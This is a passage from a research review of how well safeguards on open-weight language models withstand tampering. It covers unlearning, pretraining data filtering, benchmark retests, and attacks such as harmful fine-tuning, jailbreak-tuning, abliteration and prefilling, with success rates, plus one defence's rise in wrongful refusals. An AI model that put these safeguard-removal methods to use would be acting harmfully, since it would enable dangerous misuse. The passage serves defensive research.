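NPO held up better than RMU and refusal training under every attack in Łucki and colleagues' table, and they saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But it lowered the MMLU score by six points, and the WMDP score still rose from 29.5% to 52.7% after ten examples and recovered fully after 1,000. Hu and colleagues reversed NPO about as easily as the alternatives. It seems to suppress knowledge somewhat more deeply than the other methods, but with a greater loss of general capability.

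*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a smaller experiment posted on an online forum, removed directions from the activations and found a similar order. The RMU model recovered substantially, the NPO model recovered 64% of what it had lost, and the gradient difference model showed no confirmed recovery. But a model that passes one test for hidden knowledge can fail another. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the gradient difference model with the best unlearning score went from 25% to 67% under tampering, even though unlearning had left it barely able to hold a conversation.

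*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark covering thirteen unlearning methods, describes another family of methods that leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs, for example by altering the input or the activations. These methods preserve general ability but may only suppress outputs without removing the underlying knowledge. They don't protect an open-weight model because, as with the filters on a company's servers, anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

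Deeb and Roger point out that making knowledge sufficiently hard to reach may be enough for safety, even if the knowledge isn't removed. For an open-weight model, that difficulty depends on how much training recovery takes, and 16 steps of fine-tuning is very little. To judge whether a better method had made recovery difficult, researchers would need to compare the unlearned model with one that had never learned the material, which would show how much training it takes to acquire the knowledge from scratch.

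## Filtering the training data: the defence that lasted longer

The most direct way to stop a model from learning something is to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, and then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that these models resisted fine-tuning much more than models with post-training defences had. Other groups have since tested filtering on their own models, and some of their results are much less favourable.

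### How the filter worked

The filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from papers in the WMDP forget set. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. This text search takes little compute, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed it.

On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The second stage therefore checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. It uses a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 documents to tell biothreat-related text from ordinary biology and everything else.

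Using both stages throughout training added less than 1% to the computation:

```
training:   8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ weights) × (5.50 × 10¹¹ tokens)  ≈  3.14 × 10²² operations
filtering:  2.62 × 10²⁰ operations  ≈  0.83% of training
```

The value 8.32 is the number of operations per weight per token that the team measured in its own runs. The filtering figure includes building the blocklist and training the classifier. Using the classifier only in the last phase of training reduces the added compute to 0.61%.

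The models have 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more instructional and specialist text. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the last phase. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 4.96%.

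O'Brien and colleagues could not rely on the usual WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of it right. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers measure how probable it finds each one. These are the percentage scores before any attack:

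| Model | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering did little or no damage to general ability. (The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.) The effect on biothreat knowledge is harder to judge. On the second test, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, but on multiple choice they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, because the team stopped training once it reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology test. An attacker therefore had only about 8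 to 12 points to recover.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for two passes through the whole WMDP forget set. Each attack took about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 16 and used 305 million tokens. Two attacks used full-parameter fine-tuning and two used LoRA.

They ran the same attacks on unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking (the post-training defence that Che and colleagues tested as Representation Rerouting), with and without latent adversarial training. They report that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences. They did not test TAR because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had done badly in other people's tests.

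The filtered models also passed a test that RepNoise had failed. When the team fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, their biothreat scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Filtering came second in only one tampering test, an attack on the model's activations that was scored with multiple-choice questions. It did better when the researchers scored the options separately, so they suspect that the attack taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

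The retests of RepNoise and TAR are a reason for some caution about the headline figure. All four fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the paper plots their average and spread rather than showing the strongest run separately. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks as well as they could, but other attacks would probably extract more from the models.

They also say 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single full-parameter run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They interpret the experiment as showing that the lost performance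 returns within 10,000 steps.

Their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the test questions, and the forget set consists of published papers. Truly hazardous material could well be harder to assemble. It is still unclear how much of it an attacker would need.

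### Why ignorance should last longer than concealment

Fine-tuning an unlearned model mostly uncovers knowledge that is still there, but a filtered model has much less to uncover, so the attacker has to supply the missing facts. Teaching the model one of those facts doesn't teach it unrelated ones.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this difference more directly. They took a model that had learned some unwanted material and trained it to imitate an "oracle", a model that had never been exposed to that material. This is close to the best that unlearning by fine-tuning can do, because the aim is to produce the same outputs as a model that never learned the material. A few steps of further fine-tuning still reversed the unlearning. So two models can behave almost identically but differ greatly in how fast an attacker can restore the unwanted capability.

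Lee and colleagues then distilled an unlearned model, meaning they trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. The new model learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capabilities, presumably because it had never had the weights in which the old model stored them. Developers already use distillation widely, so they could add an unlearning step before it. Lee and colleagues also propose a method, UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then distils the unlearned model into that damaged copy. They report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP as well.

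The evidence for distillation comes from the method's developers and is small in scale. O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks ran for at most 500 steps.

A filtered model can learn from an attacker's text much as it would have learned from the unfiltered training data, and it already knows the language and general science that the text builds on. Casper therefore went too far when he said, in the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the filtering study, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

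### Tests by other groups

The four studies in this part trained their own filtered models rather than attacking the ones O'Brien and colleagues released, so they test filtering as a method but do not check the original measurements.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, using whichever learning rate got there fastest. Undoing document-level filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues had used, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

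Their own method, which removes medical words and phrases wherever they occur, did much better. If an article about farming includes a medical aside, only the aside is removed. Undoing this filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The largest model trained this way was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

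In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran the same kind of test on both forms of filtering and on their own method. The table shows how many millions of fine-tuning tokens were needed to match the unfiltered model on medical papers. They applied RMU to models already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column shows how much it adds to document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
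|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

100,000 tokens were enough to undo the protection that document filtering alone gave the largest model. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 3,000 times as many. The two studies used different models, subjects and filters, but much of the gap may come from what each counted as recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough facts to answer questions about them. Prediction loss may therefore make a filter look weaker than it is, but a short multiple-choice test gives noisy results when the model is weak.

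DETER, developed by Glarou and Jaggi, adds active suppression to filtering. It keeps the most medical of the removed documents and takes one step of gradient ascent on them after every 50 ordinary training steps. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by mixing documents with false biology into the last phase of training, but they found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the biothreat scores. In the largest model, recovery took 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone. The model's loss on general text barely changed, though its loss on biology questions rose somewhat more. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi call such budgets small. Their test of filtering was independent, but their test of DETER was not, so others still need to retest the 20-fold increase.

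It is unclear whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, filtered subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They then attacked every model by training it on about half a million tokens of the removed kind of text, which restored less of the missing capability in the larger models. Part of this trend follows from the experiment's design, because an attack of fixed size is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, by contrast, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew.

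Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery did take more computation in larger models, but still very little. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Developers usually release these models' weights and often exclude virus data from training as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the removed families. Full recovery took at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 650 million parameters and between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ for one with 3 billion. Even the highest figure is less than $80 of computing time. They conclude that filtering is not durable against an attacker with modest resources and the right data, which for proteins is mostly public.

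This team shares no authors with *Deep Ignorance*, but both teams include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. The later paper still calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far for language models. The two papers differ mainly on whether it is good enough.

All these results also depend on finding the text to remove. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered model did as well on the hazardous subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Their own method, which sends text on each hazardous subject to a separate module that the developer can delete before release, lowered that figure to 60%. Casper and colleagues add that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example.

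### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An attacker could therefore make up for much of the missing knowledge by connecting such a model to a search tool, without changing its weights.

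How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little if the only difficulty is finding a fact. It could add more if the user can't understand the paper or needs to combine information from many papers. A multiple-choice question about one abstract doesn't test that kind of help.

Adding circuit breaking partly closed this gap. Models with both defences resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt, and they were also more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on their activations. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

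### Toxicity and the gpt-oss filter

The good results for filtering come from removing technical knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones with the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one of these filtered models themselves and found that its variants were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm.

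They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. Insulting someone takes no special information. Rathi and Radford similarly note that removing toxic text from the training data still leaves nearly all the words that toxic text uses. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far, and it implies that filtering can't replace refusal training for harms that need little expertise.

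Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but less well for narrow topics within them. They leave open whether it can work for skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with the skills needed for defence.

Filtering the training data of a much larger model, gpt-oss, had no visible effect. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing, and gpt-oss then did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

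Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering, which fairly describes the outcome. But it is weak evidence against the stricter filters in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half of the documents that contain it. It also provides little evidence about durability, since there was no measurable loss of knowledge for an attacker to reverse. Other large developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it, or how they checked the result.

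## Larger retests in 2026 and attacks without fine-tuning

The first retest, by Qi and colleagues, covered only RepNoise and TAR. Researchers have since published dozens of methods for making a finished model's safeguards survive tampering. The developers usually tested these methods with their own attacks, data and scoring, so the results are hard to compare. In 2026 several groups tested many models and defences against the same attacks, and others tried attacks that involve no training.

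### The same nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defences under the strongest attacks they could find. Two of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, as ordinary users do. Six fine-tune it on harmful data. They include plain full-parameter and LoRA training, a multilingual version, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak-style wording. The last attack disturbs the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights.

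The TAR retest had shown how much an attack's success depends on settings like the learning rate. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues therefore had a search program try 40 combinations of settings, which makes 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 attacks in all. They report the best result the attacker could get without damaging the model much:

```
reported score = highest StrongREJECT score among the attacked models

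provided that    MMLU-Pro after attack  ≥  0.9 × MMLU-Pro before attack
```

Without the condition, a search for the highest StrongREJECT score can select a badly damaged model whose answers look harmful but have little practical use. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B from full-parameter fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary, and raising it to 20% gave higher harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. But MMLU-Pro seems to be a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. The researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that scores 45%, a 10% drop is about 25 questions,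 so chance could put a borderline attack on either side of the limit.

Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, though some were far from safe before any tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, started at 0.64. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain full-parameter fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker loses little by using the most common methods.

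Larger models did no better. In a smaller search, LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

Hossain and colleagues included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences already added among their 21 models, using weights published by the defences' developers. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original model. About 0.08 of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attacker only had to keep the TAR model above about 0.16. TAR's advantage therefore comes from comparing an attacked model that was still capable with one that was already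 poor before the attack.

CRL, a later method that builds on circuit breaking, left MMLU-Pro at about 0.45. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

An earlier abstract of the paper by Hossain and colleagues named the Triplet method as a leading defence. The version for the KDD conference in August 2026 drops that finding and concludes that current defences largely fail.

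### Seven defences rebuilt from their recipes

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences with their original default settings and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of them was Booster, a 2025 method that simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that the step achieves little. In simplified form, its loss is

```
L = L_align(θ) + λ · [ L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′) ]
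```

L_align is the loss term that keeps the model safe and useful, L_h is the loss on harmful answers, θ′ denotes the weights after the simulated step, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The difference in brackets is the attacker's progress in that one step, whereas TAR simulates 64 steps.

T-Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests when its activations are disturbed. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated subject, in the hope that an attacker who reverses this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

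Four of the seven methods (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models. T-Vaccine and a method called CTRL mostly produced models too weak to be useful. They cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, about what guessing would give, and the average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. When MMLU-Pro scores are that low, the 10% limit can't separate useful models from useless ones.

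### Better results against weaker attackers

Several of these methods were not meant to stop a determined attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker LoRA attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. These conditions are closer to those of an honest user whose training data contains a few bad examples.

They first searched for the strongest version of the weakened attack on each undefended model, then tuned Booster and TAR to resist it. Finally, they searched again for the best attack on each defended model. This second search makes the results more convincing because it let the attacker adjust to the defence.

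With tuning, Booster reduced the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the defences' harm to capabilities in five of six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 0.08 with tuning and by 0.14 without it.

Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version, tuned or untuned, still scored at least 0.82. A developer could reasonably use a tuned Booster to reduce accidents, at least on a model where it works as well as it did on Qwen3-8B. Relying on it against anyone with a collection of harmful examples and a few hours would be a mistake.

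### Training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, let the attacker keep training but gave no other new advantage. They applied six defences, including Booster and SDD, to four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way and ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

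All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one the attacker started from, and the StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. This is a weak test by itself, since even a rise of 0.022 counts and a defence can be useful without preventing every increase. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, practically the same as the undefended model's 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so the delay was often short.

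One defence, VAA, withstood attack on one model, Zephyr-7B. VAA trains a model to stay safe when its weights change slightly, and concentrates on the safety examples that the model is handling worst. Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA had lowered the model's average on four general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and the attack at the highest learning rate lowered it further, to 0.378. On Qwen3-8B, however, an attack on VAA raised harmfulness to 0.241 by the end, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker might not want the resulting model, though the original developer's users might not want the defended one either.

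Each run used a single random seed, so a run with a different seed might break VAA on Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also note that three passes is a limited budget, and that they can't tell whether VAA would withstand more.

### Scoring the whole course of an attack

A model that stays safe for 400 steps of an attack and then gives way resists better than one that gives way after 50, but a test before and after the attack would score them the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

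```
Safety(t)      =  1 − accuracy on WMDP biology questions after t steps
Capability(t)  =  average accuracy on three general tests after t steps

TRI  =  ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt
```

T is the length of the attack. The published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages over the attack, with the integral divided by T. A model that gets 30% of the WMDP questions and 60% of the general ones right throughout the attack scores (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. Multiplying the two parts at each moment prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one stage and capable at another.

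The researchers ran four full-parameter attacks on each of eleven models. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini did best, at 0.358. Llama 3 scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training and 0.297 with Representation Rerouting. TAR came last, at 0.145 in the paper's ranking and 0.161 in the paper's text. Its average capability was 0.144 and its average safety was 0.917, which means that it got about 8% of the WMDP questions right. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. This agrees with the gibberish that Qi and colleagues found.

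The ranking is weak evidence for latent adversarial training. The undefended Llama scored 0.316, only 0.005 lower than the model with that defence, and changing the attack's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The comparison also used different models, Llama 3.1 without defences and Llama 3 with them, and each test had only 100 questions.

The TRI has a more basic problem when used to rank unrelated models, because it penalizes knowledge of biology even in models that never had a safeguard. An undefended model that scored 80% on every test would get 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, about the same as TAR. The TRI is more useful for comparing one model with and without a defence. Even then, the average over the attack shouldn't replace the worst case, because an attacker can stop when the model is most useful to them and keep that version.

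### SEAM and attacks that need no training

SEAM, a defence that Wang, Zhu and Wang published in 2025, lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. It does this by training the gradients of two losses to point in opposite directions:

```
L_SD = cos( ∇L_harm(θ), ∇L_benign(θ) )
```

L_harm is the loss on harmful answers and L_benign is the loss on ordinary tasks. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed, so training pushes it towards −1. To see why this should hurt an attacker, consider one step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η. For a small step,

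```
L_benign(θ − η∇L_harm)  ≈  L_benign(θ) − η · ∇L_benign · ∇L_harm
```

If the gradients are opposed, their dot product is negative, so the loss on ordinary tasks goes up. The attacker gets a model that is more willing to help with harm but less capable overall. SEAM's training also raises the loss on harmful answers directly and teaches the model to refuse.

The trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR's refusal training with two well-known attacks that don't. Abliteration edits the weights to remove a direction in the activations that the model relies on to refuse. Prefilling supplies the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Neither needs any training, so an attacker would probably try them before fine-tuning. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

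| Source of requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
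| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise all their experiments with these collections by saying that attacks raised the share of requests that succeeded from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although for TAR on HarmBench the share was already 29% without an attack. Abliteration caused nearly all of the increase on this model, though prefilling was more effective on smaller ones.

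The abliteration figures favor the attacker because the researchers made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version complied. This gave the grader 96 chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. But with only ten versions, chosen for their success on other requests, the attack kept 85% of its full success rate on average. Against SEAM, a single version picked at random had a success rate of only 4% or 5%.

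With the full search of 96 versions, TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM on all three sets of requests. It isn't clear by how much, because one table in the paper gives TAR's HarmBench result as 33% and another gives 77% for what should be the same search. When the attacker tried only 20 or fewer versions picked at random, SEAM resisted better on AdvBench and HarmBench. Ten random versions, for example, succeeded on 59% of HarmBench requests against TAR and 36% against SEAM. In a later experiment with BeaverTails requests and the same base model, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score more, from 68.0% to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM.

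That later experiment included fine-tuning attacks on three more defences. After fine-tuning, 76.6% of harmful requests succeeded against the undefended model, compared with 75.8% with RepNoise, 71.8% with Booster, 56.8% with Vaccine (the method that T-Vaccine adapts) and 50.4% with TAR. SEAM was designed to resist this kind of attack, but it only reduced the rate to 73.4%.

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART abliterates a copy of the model, then adjusts the original weights to make the copy worse at giving harmful answers. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, ART cut abliteration's success from 93% to 49% on its own, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. On its own, it also made the model wrongly refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. The best combination on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct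 was TAR with ART, which let through 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration. ART's developers tested it against the same kind of attack it trains against, and TAR looked stronger than it was because it was tested the same way.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, extends the result to other kinds of model by testing Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B. Altering the models' activations to remove refusals, or combining prefilling with malicious standing instructions, substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. SafeLM is the most interesting of the three because its developers built safety into its pretraining. Its weakness doesn't contradict the better results for filtering, which came from removing technical knowledge.

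### Defences published since June 2026

PATCHER, from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, tries to fix TAR's short simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how it runs a 300-step attack on a copy of the model and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model to keep giving safe answers both with and without that change:

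```
L = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)
```

L_safe is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on safe answers, and α is 0.5. PATCHER uses the same δ for 1,000 training steps before simulating a new attack. Fifteen rounds therefore need 4,500 steps of simulated fine-tuning, compared with 48,000 for TAR's hazardous-knowledge safeguard.

In the main test, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 21% of the time against PATCHER, 51% against ordinary safety training and 88% against TAR. However, the team had changed the length of TAR's training to match the other methods, so TAR may be capable of better results.

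The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on which model grades the answers. In the main results, graded by Qwen3-Max, PATCHER reduced the attack success rate by well over half compared with ordinary safety training. When four other models graded the same experiment, the average success rate was only 14% to 22% against ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% against PATCHER. The rate was still lower against PATCHER with every grader, but only by about a quarter.

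The team also reports attacks that work much better. Changing the learning rate is one of the first things an attacker would try, and raising it from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ brought the success rate to 64%. LoRA at the higher rate reached 61% to 63%. A short warm-up made little difference, which is encouraging because it suggests that PATCHER doesn't rely on an unstable start the way TAR seems to.

Other new work has different aims. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can prevent a released model from later learning a chosen skill from new data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving people who strip out a model's safety training.

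In a theoretical paper from October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that two versions of a model can behave identically and contain the same information but respond differently to fine-tuning. They construct a case in which the relevant mutual information is zero and one gradient step still restores the capability. The case is artificial, so it doesn't mean that filtered models usually recover so fast. But a developer can't guarantee slow recovery just by measuring what information the model contains at release, and has to consider how training will change it.

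Hossain, Zloczower, Kuo and the PATCHER team tested defences only on models with about eight billion weights or fewer. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called some of the newer approaches promising in concept but said that nobody had yet demonstrated them on models as large as the leading ones.

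## Release decisions that assume the safeguards will be removed

A developer can also assume that someone will strip the safeguards from a model and ask whether releasing it would still be acceptable. To find out, the developer removes the safeguards first and measures what the resulting model can do. The decision then doesn't depend on how many fine-tuning steps the safeguards withstand.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such testing as a crucial step for open releases. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call it a necessary step.

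### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

The best-documented example is the August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. They assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, a good training system, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. Most tests of tamper resistance assume a much weaker attacker.

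To play this attacker, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability, as measured by GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and laboratory troubleshooting while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

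The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below the "High" level in its risk framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

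| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
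| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated network attacks, without hints | Both 0% | Not tested |

The written-answer test shows why testing only the released version of a model can mislead. That version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above their approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

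The extra training improved cybersecurity performance much less. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and the browser rarely helped. The model often failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on promising approaches.

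An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help by fitting a curve to their results:

```
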